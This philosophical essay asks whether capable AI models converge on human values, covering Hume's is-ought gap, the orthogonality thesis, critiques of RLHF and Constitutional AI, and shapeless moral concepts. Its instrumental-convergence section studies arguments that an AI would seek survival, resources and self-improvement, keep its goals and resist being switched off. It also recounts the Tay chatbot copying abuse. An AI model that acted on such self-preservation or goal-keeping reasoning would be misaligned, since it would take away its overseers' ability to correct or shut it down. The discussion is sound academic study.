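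A language model that learns to predict how people talk about promises is, at least at first, like an anthropologist who describes a community's norms without accepting them. It can learn that nearly everyone who writes about promises thinks Jones ought to pay. Flew quotes Karl Popper's remark that most people's agreement with the norm "Thou shalt not steal" is a sociological fact, whereas the norm itself is not a fact. The model needs only the sociological fact to predict what people say, so something else would have to make it accept the norm.

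### Direction of fit

The argument so far concerns deduction, but people don't usually deduce their goals. A child who wants a dog, for example, hasn't inferred that desire from anything. To show that a model could know everything and still lack our goals, a defender of this view also needs to explain how goals differ from beliefs.

The usual account starts with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down everything he buys. The two lists might be identical. But suppose both include "butter" and the man bought margarine. The detective can correct his mistake by changing his list, but the shopper's mistake is in what he bought, so changing his list won't correct it.

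Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, like the detective's list, whereas the world is supposed to change to fit desires, as it is with the shopper's list. In a 1987 paper, *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Michael Smith explained the difference by what the two states tend to do. Seeing that there is no milk in the fridge tends to end your belief that there is some, but if you want milk to be there, seeing that there is none tends to send you to the shop.

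Pretraining treats everything a network produces like a detective's list of what a shopper buys, which is corrected if it doesn't match the purchases. When the network predicts a document badly, the developers' software adjusts the network's weights, not the document. This improves the network's representation of what people write, including what they write about right and wrong. No step in pretraining scores the network on what it wants.

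Some philosophers think that moral beliefs both describe the world and motivate action, so anyone who really believes cruelty is wrong is already inclined to avoid it. If they are right, a model with true moral beliefs would need no separate desire to act on them. But someone who thinks facts leave values open can accept this and reply that the model doesn't have such beliefs yet. It has beliefs about which things people call cruel, and those don't motivate anyone who doesn't care what people think.

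### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom applied a similar idea to machines in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. This definition makes the thesis easier to defend than it sounds. Bostrom can agree with a critic that a mind devoted to making paperclips would be foolish, or even irrational in some deep sense, because he claims only that it could be very good at getting paperclips made.

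Some combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, which is why the claim includes the word "almost". A thermostat can't have the goal of reforming the tax system, because it has no way to represent one. But since a system must be able to represent a goal to have it, a more capable system has a wider range of possible goals.

The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. Someone could accept it and still expect nearly every real system to have goals much like ours, just as they could accept that a coin could land heads a hundred times in a row without expecting it to. So a defender of the first view must also show that the process that makes models' representations alike doesn't make their goals alike too.

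### What the three pressures leave alone

Suppose two forecasters both give rain tomorrow a 70% chance. One grows barley and wants rain, while the other is getting married in a field and wants sun. A common way to score a forecast, and the one developers use in pretraining, is to take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Lower scores are better. Both forecasters score −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, if it rains and −ln 0.3, or about 1.20, if it stays dry. Their scores will stay equal for as long as they make the same forecasts, even though they want different weather.

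Of the three pressures toward a shared representation, neither more tasks nor a larger network separates the two forecasters. Given more tasks, they can also agree about hail, the level of the river and the price of marquees. A larger network only brings each forecaster closer to the best available forecast, which is the same for both.

Simplicity is a harder case because a bias toward simple networks might favour simpler goals. But wanting more rain looks as simple as wanting less. And if a network's preference for rain has no effect on its predictions, weight decay will shrink the weights behind that preference toward zero. Training of this kind would therefore favour a meteorologist who doesn't care about the weather over the barley grower or the bride. This fits the earlier worry that a well-informed model might be indifferent.

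The argument covers only training on predictions. Developers who reward a system for what it does can easily tell the barley grower from the bride, for instance by letting each decide whether to seed the clouds. But any similarity in what the systems pursue then comes from the developers' choice of reward. Developers who wanted rain would get different systems from developers who wanted sun.

### One kernel and six rankings

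The kernel leaves preferences open in the same way. In an earlier example, flipping every vector in a model left the kernel unchanged. Here the vectors themselves stay fixed. Suppose a town council is deciding what to do with an empty lot, and a model represents the three options by how much greenery and how much parking they provide:

- A, a park: (1, 0)
- B, a park with some parking spaces: (0.8, 0.6)
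- C, a car park: (0, 1)

The kernel says that A and B have a similarity of 0.8, B and C of 0.6, and A and C of 0. To turn these vectors into preferences, the model needs a readout, a list of weights *w* that converts each vector into a single score by taking the inner product. With *w* = (1, 0), only greenery counts, and the model ranks A over B over C. With −*w*, greenery counts against an option, as it might for somebody with bad hay fever, and the ranking reverses. Other readouts produce the remaining orders:

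| Readout | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | A, B, C |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.8 | 0 | C, B, A |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | B, A, C |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | −0.8 | −1 | −0.6 | C, A, B |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.8 | B, C, A |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.6 | −0.96 | −0.8 | A, C, B |

All six rankings of the three options are compatible with one representation and therefore with one kernel. The six readouts also have the same length, 1, so a penalty on large weights wouldn't favour any of them. The example has the same structure as Russell's proof, in which she holds the possible worlds fixed and moves the stars. Here the representation is fixed and only the readout changes.

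The kernel does put limits on the scores. For any two options *x* and *y*, the difference between their scores can be no larger than the length of the readout times the distance between their vectors:

|*w*·*x* − *w*·*y*| ≤ ‖*w*‖ ‖*x* − *y*‖

The distance between two vectors follows from the kernel, because ‖*x* − *y*‖² = K(*x*, *x*) + K(*y*, *y*) − 2K(*x*, *y*). For the two parks this is 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, so their vectors are about 0.63 apart, whereas the park and the car park are about 1.41 apart. A readout of length 1 therefore can't give the two parks scores that differ by more than about 0.63. To score the park very high and the park with parking spaces very low, a model would need much larger weights, which weight decay discourages.

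This gives some support to people who expect values to converge. If capable models share a kernel, and their preferences come from readouts of modest size, they will tend to treat similar things similarly. For example, a preference for parks on Tuesdays and car parks on every other day would be hard to reproduce in a model whose vectors for Tuesdays and other days were nearly the same. Convergence could thus rule out many of the more bizarre values, but it couldn't rule out −*w*, because the bound limits only how far apart two scores are, not which is higher.

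Even this much calls for caution, because the bound depends on distances, and the 2026 studies found that models match less closely on distances than on which inputs are related. The bound also assumes a linear readout, whereas the later layers of a real network can transform a representation nonlinearly. A small difference in the vectors, such as one that reflects whether the cyclist had the owner's permission, can then greatly change what the model recommends.

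### Freedom of speech in pictures

Huh and colleagues think no image can convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is directly about values. They credit the example to an anonymous reviewer and pair it with the opposite question of whether words can really describe what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse.

A longer description of the eclipse can add details such as the drop in temperature and the birds going quiet, but a sharper photograph doesn't help in the same way with free speech. People who disagree about free speech could all accept a photograph of a woman on a soapbox or a censor at his desk as accurate. Unlike the photographs, the sentence about free speech refers to an abstract principle and takes a side.

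For models that learn only from images, the example casts doubt on step (2) of the extension argument, because the evaluation may not be in their data. The example is a weaker objection for language models, which read such sentences. But "I believe in the freedom of speech" and "I don't believe in the freedom of speech" concern the same principle and appear in the same arguments, so a model needs to represent both to predict either. As with fairness, representing the dispute in the same way wouldn't settle it.

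### The objection from induction

A critic can reply that the first view sets an impossible standard, because past data don't entail any forecast either. Ten thousand recorded sunrises don't prove that there will be another tomorrow, and Russell derives the barrier between past and future from the same general theorem as the barrier between "is" and "ought". Models still forecast well because they rely on assumptions, such as that simple patterns will continue. If a reasonable assumption is enough for a learner to infer the future from the past, perhaps another would let it infer values from facts.

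This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that Hume's Law alone settles the matter, because models would learn almost nothing if they could learn only what the data entailed. A defender of the view needs to explain how final goals differ from forecasts, and the most plausible difference is that later data can correct a forecast but not a final goal.

Suppose two models have a year's records of the 8:15 bus. One expects it to run tomorrow, and the other expects that it won't because the school holidays are starting. The records fit both predictions. By 8:30 tomorrow, one model will have been wrong, and training can adjust it. Observation can't settle the difference between the barley grower and the bride in this way, because they expect the same weather and nothing that happens can surprise one of them more than the other.

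People want most things as a means to something else, and they often revise those wants when they learn new facts. A barley grower wants rain for the sake of his crop, and would stop wanting it if he found that the field was already waterlogged. He may want the crop for the money, and could learn that nobody is buying barley. His reasons will eventually end in a final goal, something he wants for its own sake, perhaps his children's happiness. He could still learn a great deal about how to achieve it, but no measurement would show that he was mistaken to want it.

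Experience can also change final goals. Someone who works in a hospice for a year may come to care about different things. A person who thinks facts leave values open can accept this and deny only that everyone who learns the same facts must change in the same way. Another worker could learn just as much, and predict just as accurately, but come out wanting never to think about death again.

The critic can still reply that people could give a model an assumption that connects facts to values, for instance that one ought to do whatever people would approve of after careful reflection. The model could then use its factual knowledge to work out the rest. Many people would find such an assumption reasonable, and using it is compatible with the first view. But people would have to supply it, since a model with a different assumption could predict the world equally well. It is therefore still possible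 to give AI systems good values despite the gap between "is" and "ought", but somebody has to choose some of what goes into them.

### The gap in alignment training

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that the methods developers use to give models human values all run into Hume's gap. The most common is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies and choose the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Spizzirri points out that the comparisons record only what people chose. Someone might choose a reply out of deep conviction, on a whim, to conform, because they misread it, or to influence how the model turns out. The recorded choice is the same in every case, and he argues that collecting more choices won't remove the ambiguity.

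Constitutional AI seems to avoid the problem, because it starts from written principles that already contain "oughts". The model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles, then learns from the revisions. Spizzirri replies that the model is still learning from descriptive data. It gets examples of which revisions count as complying, and it could learn to match them without understanding why anyone should comply.

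Spizzirri argues that we only move the gap if we assume from the start that people have a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much they value it, and use their behaviour only to estimate the numbers. No one then derives an "ought" from an "is", because the framework supplies the "ought" and the data fill in the details. But in his view, to assume that human values take this form is already to take a position on values, even if it looks like a technical convenience. He also thinks the assumption is false. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so there may be no correct rate at which to trade one for the other. The readouts in the town council example also assume a utility function, since they give every option a single score.

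The answer is right, but moving the gap can still be worthwhile. Assuming that people have utility functions is bolder than assuming that their considered preferences matter, and developers could defend the second assumption without the first. If every method needs some assumption about values, as the first view implies, then a method should be judged on whether its assumption is good, since making one is no objection to it.

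Spizzirri also treats two different problems as one. The first is how to infer what people value from what they choose. More evidence often helps with this. You can ask someone again next week to see whether their choice was a whim, or explain the reply to see whether they had misread it. How much such evidence can establish is a question about underdetermination, not the is-ought gap. The second problem, which is the is-ought gap, is whether a model ought to pursue what people value. It would remain even if you could infer their values perfectly.

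Spizzirri's own proposal is to stop treating values as a fixed target. He argues that trouble starts when developers freeze a specification, because a capable system will change the world that the specification was meant for. He wants systems whose values keep developing through their dealings with people, and he leaves open whether anyone can build them. That might help with a changing world, but it is harder to see how it would help with Hume's gap, because continued dealings with people also supply facts about what those people say and do. Spizzirri makes this point against retraining when he says that new data don't justify a norm merely by being more recent.

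Children, too, get frowns, praise, stories and punishments, none of which entails that they ought to be kind, and many of them become kind anyway. Hume's gap limits what one can infer from such evidence, but training changes a network by cause and effect, so it can produce a decent disposition without proving that the disposition is right.

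## The view that human evaluation is a pattern models can learn

Someone who accepts Hume's Law can still expect models to learn what people value. "Theft is wrong" may not follow from any description of the world, but "people think theft is wrong" is a true description of the world. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) opposes copying human values, yet it classes "Many people find deception to be unethical" as a descriptive statement, alongside "The grass is green". In terms of Russell's proof, moving the gold stars changes which acts are wrong but not what anyone has written about those acts.

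The second of the three views holds that a model that learns from human data has to learn evaluative structure, the pattern in what people call good, bad, right, wrong, better or worse.

### "Theft" and "wrong" in a million passages

Suppose someone collects a million short passages of English. "Theft" appears in 2,000 of them and "wrong" in 20,000. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, they would appear together in about 40 passages, but suppose they appear together in 200. Their pointwise mutual information, the quantity in Huh and colleagues' proof, is then

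PMI(theft, wrong) = ln (200 / 40) = ln 5 ≈ 1.61

Suppose that "handbag" appears in 1,000 passages and that ten of these also mention theft, when two would be expected by chance. The PMI of "theft" and "handbag" is then also ln 5. Although the earlier pair reflects what people think of thieves and this one reflects what thieves take, learning either association helps a model predict text for the same reason.

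A language model predicts each word from everything that comes before it, so it can capture evaluations that counts of word pairs miss. "Theft is wrong" and "there's nothing wrong with theft" add equally to the count for "theft" and "wrong". Suppose "wrong" makes up one word in 5,000 overall but follows the opening "Stealing from your grandmother is" one time in ten. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the opening and the word is ln (0.1 / 0.0002), or about 6.2. If "fine" is just as common overall but follows that opening only one time in 10,000, its PMI is ln (0.0001 / 0.0002), or about −0.7. These figures are invented, but they show how word statistics can reflect whether a judgement is positive or negative.

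Text also records evaluations that contain no moral words. In a story where a man pockets the money from a charity tin, his friends may stop calling him. A model that had not learned to connect the theft with their reaction would be bad at predicting how such a story continues.

A small network can finish the sentence about the grandmother. Cases that nobody has written about are harder, such as whether it is wrong to charge your car from a neighbour's outdoor socket while he is on holiday. To predict what people would say about these, a model must have learned something that carries over from the cases it has read. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether there is any such thing to learn.

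### McDowell on shapeless concepts

The philosopher Margaret Little thinks nobody can say what cruel acts have in common without using the idea of cruelty. She gives the examples of kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party, all of which can be cruel. A doctor who puts a needle into a patient's spine may cause more pain than any of these without being cruel. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* traces Little's idea to a 1981 paper by John McDowell.

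McDowell accepted that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way, a kind of dependence philosophers call supervenience. He argued that supervenience leaves open whether cruel acts share anything you could describe in non-evaluative terms. If they don't, cruelty is a "shapeless" evaluative concept, and you could study a long list of cruel acts, described only by who did what to whom, and still not know whether the next act belongs on it.

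McDowell argued against a theory about words such as "cruel" and "generous", which seem to describe an act and judge it at the same time. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* explains that non-cognitivists think such concepts combine a description with an evaluation, and that the two can be separated. On that theory, a person could learn which acts count as cruel without engaging with the evaluation. McDowell replied that there may be no separate description to learn.

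Väyrynen quotes Debbie Roberts, who finds it implausible that an outsider who didn't engage with a community's evaluations could learn to apply its evaluative words as insiders do. If she is right, the anthropologist in the village would keep getting new cases wrong, and so might a language model.

But the case for shapelessness is weak. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature. McDowell claimed only that supervenience doesn't rule it out, and the strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone defend is that evaluative concepts may be shapeless, for all we know.

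### How people extend a word to new cases

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) shows how much our moral judgements depend on descriptive information, using a sequence like this one. You hear that a woman broke a promise, and you think she did wrong. You change your mind when you hear that she did it to save a life, and change it back when you learn that many more people died as a result.

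Particularists oppose this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, perhaps the strongest claim they can defend is that the rationality of moral judgement in no way depends on moral principles, even if some exist. Jackson, Pettit and Smith take particularists to be committed to shapelessness, and they argue against it from how people learn words. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012), which defends the particularists, sets out this argument.

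A child hears people use the word "cruel" a limited number of times and then applies it to new cases, mostly as adults would. If cruel acts had no descriptive pattern in common, each new application would be a guess, and it would be hard to explain why the guesses agree so well. So the child must have learned a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

The pattern may not consist of a single shared feature. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that no one feature seems to unite all games. Tennis and chess both have a winner, while chess and patience both need concentration. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all games could still share an either-or property, such as having at least one of three features. They add that people expect moral words to follow the facts. For example, someone who opposes contraception because it is unnatural can expect to be asked why she doesn't object to spectacles.

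Tsu collects several replies. One is that a very complex pattern would be too hard for a child to learn, while a simple one should be easy to state, and nobody has stated it. Another comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people recognise robins as birds faster than they do penguins. Tsu argues that this difference would be puzzling if people were checking for one property that all birds share. They may instead have learned a prototype, a set of features that typical birds have. A third reply is that people learn rules of thumb, such as "birds fly", and also learn when not to apply them.

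Tsu also points out that people use "jade" consistently for two minerals with different structures and chemical compositions. All jade shares the property of being one mineral or the other, but he considers this trivial, since you could unite any collection by listing what is in it.

These replies do little to weaken the view that models can learn evaluative structure. That view requires only that a learner can predict what people will call cruel. A learner can do this using either prototypes or rules of thumb, even if, as a particularist can say, these aren't properties that every cruel act shares.

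McDowell instead thinks people can extend evaluative words because they share a way of life, including a sense of what is funny, outrageous or forgivable. Tsu gives the example of a grown man who puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognise this as filial piety, but a foreigner might watch several performances without seeing why. On this account, the pattern lies in how people respond to acts, and not necessarily in the acts themselves. A language model has read what sons, parents and neighbours write about duty to one's parents, so it has access to many of the responses that a foreigner who sees only the dancing lacks.

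Väyrynen argues that shapelessness isn't special to values, because philosophers have notoriously struggled to define even "horse" and "red" in independent terms. Networks recognise horses in photographs without such a definition. If "cruel" is hard to define for the same reason, that alone is no reason to think a network couldn't learn to apply it.

### What a network shows without a rule

In *Rules*, Paul Churchland argues that moral knowledge resembles skills such as playing the piano, basketball or chess. He says that no set of written rules would turn a reader into a concert pianist, and that no living creature could search a huge stock of moral rules, pick out the relevant ones and apply them in time to act. He looks to neural networks for a better account of moral knowledge.

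Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, discusses Churchland's earlier proposal that a network groups cases around prototypes. On this view, typical cases of cruelty share most of the central features, but no feature has to appear in every case, so there is no strict rule to extract. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can accept this as an account of how the network works, but they would say it has still learned a higher-level pattern, that of having enough of the central features. Tsu answers that a property an act either has or lacks can't explain why one act is a textbook case of cruelty and another only just counts, since both have the property.

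Suppose a network reads descriptions that contain no moral words and predicts people's verdicts on cases it has never seen. The descriptions must then contain information about the verdicts, which supports Jackson, Pettit and Smith. The pattern also isn't trivial in Tsu's sense, because a list of old cases wouldn't help with a new case like the neighbour's socket. And since the network gives probabilities, it can treat some cases as clearer than others. But what it has learned is spread across a great many weights that nobody could turn into a principle to teach a child, which particularists can fairly say they expected.

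McDowell could object that such a network didn't learn from descriptions alone. Its training text included people using the word "cruel", arguing about it and apologising for cruel acts, so the network was more like an apprentice than an outsider. He could add that success on a few thousand test cases wouldn't show that a descriptive pattern covers every possible case. Both points are reasonable, but neither counts against the second view, since its proponents expect models to learn evaluative structure from the ways people talk. Roberts's claim is more vulnerable, because a model that could predict insiders' verdicts without sharing any of their concerns would be the kind of outsider she says is impossible.

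Text also contains plenty of rules, even if people don't make their judgements by following them. The philosopher Andy Clark, whom Tsu also discusses, thinks people need rules that sum up their past judgements to solve moral problems together. He describes Muslim parents who want their daughter excused from school events that would bring her physically close to boys, and a head teacher who would rather let the girl decide. Clark thinks they have to start by stating their principles. Tsu thinks a story or a parable could work as well. A model that learns from such arguments is exposed to the principles and parables as well as the verdicts.

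### Are human values a natural abstraction?

Even if human evaluation follows a pattern, different learners might summarise it differently. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth hoped that predictive systems would develop a simple encoding of human values, which developers could use as a target without defining those values themselves.

Wentworth later explained that his 70% estimate was his probability that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, are natural abstractions. By then he had raised it to at least 85%. The estimate did not cover whether human values themselves are a natural abstraction, which he was less certain about.

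Two sisters might disagree about whether their 84-year-old father should still drive. They have the same understanding of what an accident would mean for him, and of what it would mean for him to depend on other people for lifts. His safety and his independence are inputs to their values, but the sisters weigh them differently. A model could have excellent concepts of safety and independence without containing any single summary of how people in general weigh them.

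The argument that most inclined Wentworth to doubt this view was that values can differ widely between cultures. In his later work on natural latents, a summary must be redundant, meaning you can work it out from any one part of the data. If the parts are different societies, and you can't tell from Danish families how Japanese families would treat the father, then no single set of weights meets this requirement. A more general claim might meet it, such as that people everywhere want their parents to be safe, but that wouldn't settle what the sisters should do about the car keys.

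Another objection is that people who want different things may form different abstractions. Suppose Ann's idea of a good dinner is pizza and Ben's is fish. They could agree that everyone wants a tasty dinner, but "tasty" covers different meals for each, so the agreement doesn't help anyone decide what to cook.

Defenders of natural abstractions answer that our wants affect which things we choose to model, but not which summaries work once we have chosen. Someone with no interest in astronomy may never think about two stars orbiting each other. If she does, she can predict their movements far more easily by treating them as two bodies than by tracking every particle. Likewise, Ann and Ben can both use the concept of food, whatever they like to eat.

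Two agents that disagree about specific options can still share some preferences at a more abstract level. Suppose there are six possible dinners. Ann ranks pizza first, then an omelette, then fish, and Ben ranks these in reverse. Both would hate the other three, which have gone off. If the dinners are described only as edible or spoiled, Ann and Ben both rank edible above spoiled, and either would accept a random choice from the edible ones. This kind of agreement is useful when the differences within the better group are small. If Ben were allergic to wheat, he would not accept a random choice, because it might be pizza.

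The objection is weaker against language models than against people. Ann may never have needed Ben's idea of a good dinner, but a model that predicts restaurant reviews by both of them needs both ideas. Models trained on similar text could therefore converge on the same collection of human abstractions, including ones that conflict with each other. This would support step (3) of the extension argument without giving the models a single set of human values to adopt.

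### When the data come from people

Researchers disagree about whether models are converging on reality itself or on the statistics of data that people produced. The second possibility is in one way more promising for values, because data that people produced includes their evaluations. If models converge on that data, they converge on those evaluations too, and nobody has to show that the physical world contains any. For example, the difference between a weed and a flower may exist only because of gardeners, but models can learn it from what gardeners have written.

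This holds only while training uses such data. A system that learned chess purely by playing against itself might become very strong, but it would have no data showing that some players think it rude to drag out a lost game. A model trained only on simulated atoms would also have no data on human evaluation. Wentworth himself accepts that abstractions depend on data. In his example, people who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but they would soon recognise it as a distinct thing if you took them somewhere snowy. A model that had never encountered human disapproval might likewise learn to recognise it quickly, but only after being shown examples.

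If models were instead converging on reality, that reality would still include people, and a complete model of it would include the fact that humans disapprove of theft. But a capable system could do well at many tasks without modelling people in any detail, so convergence on reality gives less assurance than training on text that a model will learn how humans evaluate things.

Mixed training is harder to judge, as when developers pretrain a model on human writing and then train it further on tasks that a program marks, such as solving equations or repairing code. The further training need not erase what the model learned about human evaluations, but it wouldn't correct the model if people's views changed or its representation of them became distorted. Text written by other models raises a similar problem, because it may contain human evaluations only as an earlier model represented them.

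### Bad values in the data

The data also record people lying, cheating and insulting one another, and Kim and colleagues base an objection on this. They call a method mimetic if it copies what people do, say or prefer, and anchored if it ties a machine's behaviour to values that are worth having for their own sake, such as honesty and fairness. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest except in familiar cases, such as when a gunman asks where your wife is.

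A defender of mimetic methods could supply the missing "ought" by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues agree that this would make the inference valid, but they reject the premise. Research suggests that most people cheat a little, and a machine that imitated them would do harm. People also don't want to have the values they observe in one another.

Kim and colleagues' best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter. People sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to send similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down. Kim and colleagues also describe a robotic wheelchair whose designers let it observe well-behaved pedestrians, from whom it learned to keep to the right. They suspect it would have learned to shove if it had watched crowds on a busy New York street.

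This is a strong objection to copying conduct, but people's conduct often differs from their evaluations. People who push into queues still complain when others do it. A model that learns from a wide range of text would find Tay's insults, but also many people condemning them, including Kim and colleagues. Their second point supports the view that models can learn human evaluation. If people don't want the values they observe in others, that is a fact about human evaluation, and people have written a great deal about it.

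The reply doesn't solve the problem with Tay, because a system that learns mainly from its abusers may see little of the criticism. It also doesn't address errors in the evaluations themselves. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that people judge the same behaviour as less ethical when they dislike its outcome. A model of human judgement would learn this tendency too. It could also learn that psychologists consider the tendency a bias, but only because they have identified it and described it as one.

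Sometimes the critics are in the minority. In 1838, legislators in Pennsylvania voted by 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. Kim and colleagues mention this as a warning against settling moral questions by counting votes. A model trained on that year's writing could have represented both sides accurately, but it could not have learned from the count that the 45 were right. A model trained today would also learn that later generations overwhelmingly agreed with the 45, but it has no such hindsight about current disputes.

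A model that has learned both the abuse and the condemnation can continue either, so somebody still has to choose which one the system should produce. Kim and colleagues want that choice to rest on principles, one of which is that your reasons for an action must be consistent with everyone acting on the same reasons. Suppose you steal a watch from a shop because you want it and can get away with it. If everyone in that position stole, the shop would improve its security and you could no longer get away with it, so the theft fails the test. They argue that the principle comes from logical analysis, without moral intuitions. A defender of Hume's Law would ask why anyone ought to care about passing the test.

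They still favour using what models learn from people, in a hybrid method where principles provide the standard and observation provides many of the facts. For example, pulling out of a side street before there is a gap in the traffic is wrong in some countries but acceptable in others, because drivers on the main road there expect it and make room. The principle can lead to different answers in the two places, and a machine can't apply it without knowing what local people consider acceptable, so it might wait far too long at the junction.

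## The view that the world itself favours some values

The third view is that even a model with no data on how humans evaluate things might come to share some values with other capable models, because of what the world is like. The most modest claim is that certain means are useful for almost any goal. Some people go further and say that learning changes what an agent wants, and moral realists think there are moral facts that a capable mind could discover.

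### Means that serve most ends

Whether a means serves an end is a matter of fact. If a few means help with nearly every goal, agents with very different goals could all come to seek them. Steve Omohundro argued for this in 2008, and Bostrom did so in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he called it instrumental convergence. They expect a capable AI to try to survive, keep its goals, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever it ultimately wants. An AI that wants to calculate the digits of π needs electricity, as does one that wants to cure malaria, and neither can pursue its goal if someone switches it off.

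The main challenge comes from Gallow (2024), who points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him with his projects, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because the time it would take matters more to him than the money. Likewise, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would take longer if it stopped to invent better technology.

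To find out what an agent with unknown goals would pursue, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. A function *D* gives every way the world could go, *W*, a number that is higher the more Sia wants it. Gallow draws these numbers at random. No world has a higher expected number than any other, a number is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and the number for one world tells you nothing about the number for another. Sia then takes the action *A* with the highest expected utility:

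EU(*A*) = Σ P*ᴀ*(*W*) *D*(*W*)

Here P*ᴀ*(*W*) is the probability of *W* if she does *A*, and the sum runs over all the worlds.

If Sia has to choose between gathering resources and going without, either choice is equally likely. For every set of desires that favours gathering resources, reflecting each number around the average gives an equally likely set that favours going without by the same amount. The town council's rankings reversed in the same way when the readout changed sign.

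With three or more options, some choices do become more likely than others. Suppose Gallow draws the numbers from a single bell curve. The spread of an action's expected utility is then proportional to √Σ P*ᴀ*(*W*)², which is 1 for an action with a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a coin toss between two outcomes. Averaging two random numbers tends to give a less extreme result than drawing one, so the certain action is more often the best of the options, and also more often the worst. Sia therefore leans toward actions that leave less to chance. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or improving herself would generally leave less to chance. An agent that makes itself smarter may struggle to predict what it will do next.

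He finds more support for the idea that agents keep their goals. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change her desires in a way that guarantees she will pick *a*. Three outcomes are possible, and two of them require her to keep her desires. If each is equally likely to be the one she wants most, she will keep her desires two times in three. For the same reason, she leans toward options that leave her more choices later.

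Preferring to have more choices later isn't the same as wanting to stay alive. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she survives. A preference for more choices makes her more likely to play roulette. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false.

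But Gallow's proofs depend on how he draws the desires. Someone who wants paperclips will value a world with a thousand of them about as much as a world with a thousand and one, whereas his method treats the two values as unrelated. Developers also don't choose an AI's goals at random. A system trained to run long engineering projects may well learn to secure money and electricity, because most such projects need them. Gallow sets aside the objection that training makes some desires more likely than others, and he calls for empirical work on what future systems will want. His results are therefore stronger evidence against a law for all possible minds than against a forecast about the systems people actually build.

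Even the argument that agents will try to keep their goals has critics. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a reference website that covers AI alignment, defends it with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reply that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any of its goals. This reply works better for an agent whose goal lapses than for Gandhi, who would have to swallow the pill while he still opposed murder.

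Even if Omohundro and Bostrom are right, agents that share only instrumental values can compete for the same things, and each will give them up when they stop being useful. For example, a barley grower and the owner of a nearby golf course may both want water from the same river in a dry August. Wanting the same water makes them more likely to end up in court. If it rained for a week, neither would care about the river any more.

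### Whether learning changes what an agent wants

Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) argues that intelligence and final goals are not fully independent, contrary to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that they can vary separately. Taylor rejects the strong form of orthogonality, which holds that building an intelligent agent with a given goal adds no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve that goal. She also rejects what she calls diagonality, the claim that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same.

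Her most persuasive argument is about the concepts agents use to express their goals. Suppose a man's deepest wish is to please the god of the river, and he comes to believe that the god doesn't exist. He can't carry on as before, but his new belief doesn't determine what he will do instead. He might devote himself to the river's fish, keep up the ceremonies for his neighbours' sake, or lose interest in the river altogether.

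Taylor thinks an AI would face similar problems as it learned more physics, and she knows of no satisfactory way to restate an old goal in terms of new concepts. Even "paperclip" may be a natural category mainly for minds about as intelligent as ours.

She also argues that intelligence makes preferences more consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink they started with, three pence poorer. A more intelligent agent would tend to notice and stop. But consistency only rules out circular preferences like these. All six rankings of the options for the empty lot are consistent, so an intelligent agent could hold any of them.

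Taylor uses logical induction as a model for change that is neither random nor fully determined. Logical induction is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It works like a betting market in which the traders are computer programs and a theorem prover settles the bets. The prover never settles bets on statements that can be neither proved nor disproved, so their probabilities can end up almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The algorithm still adjusts them over time to fit better with the other probabilities it assigns. Taylor suspects that an advanced agent's values would behave like these probabilities, and that no part of the agent would stay fixed while the rest of it learned.

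Nobody knows how far intelligence determines values. Taylor guesses that the two are 3 degrees apart, on a scale where 0 means that intelligence fixes an agent's values and 90 means that they are independent. A commenter on her essay suggests 60. Taylor admits that it isn't clear what question she is answering with her number.

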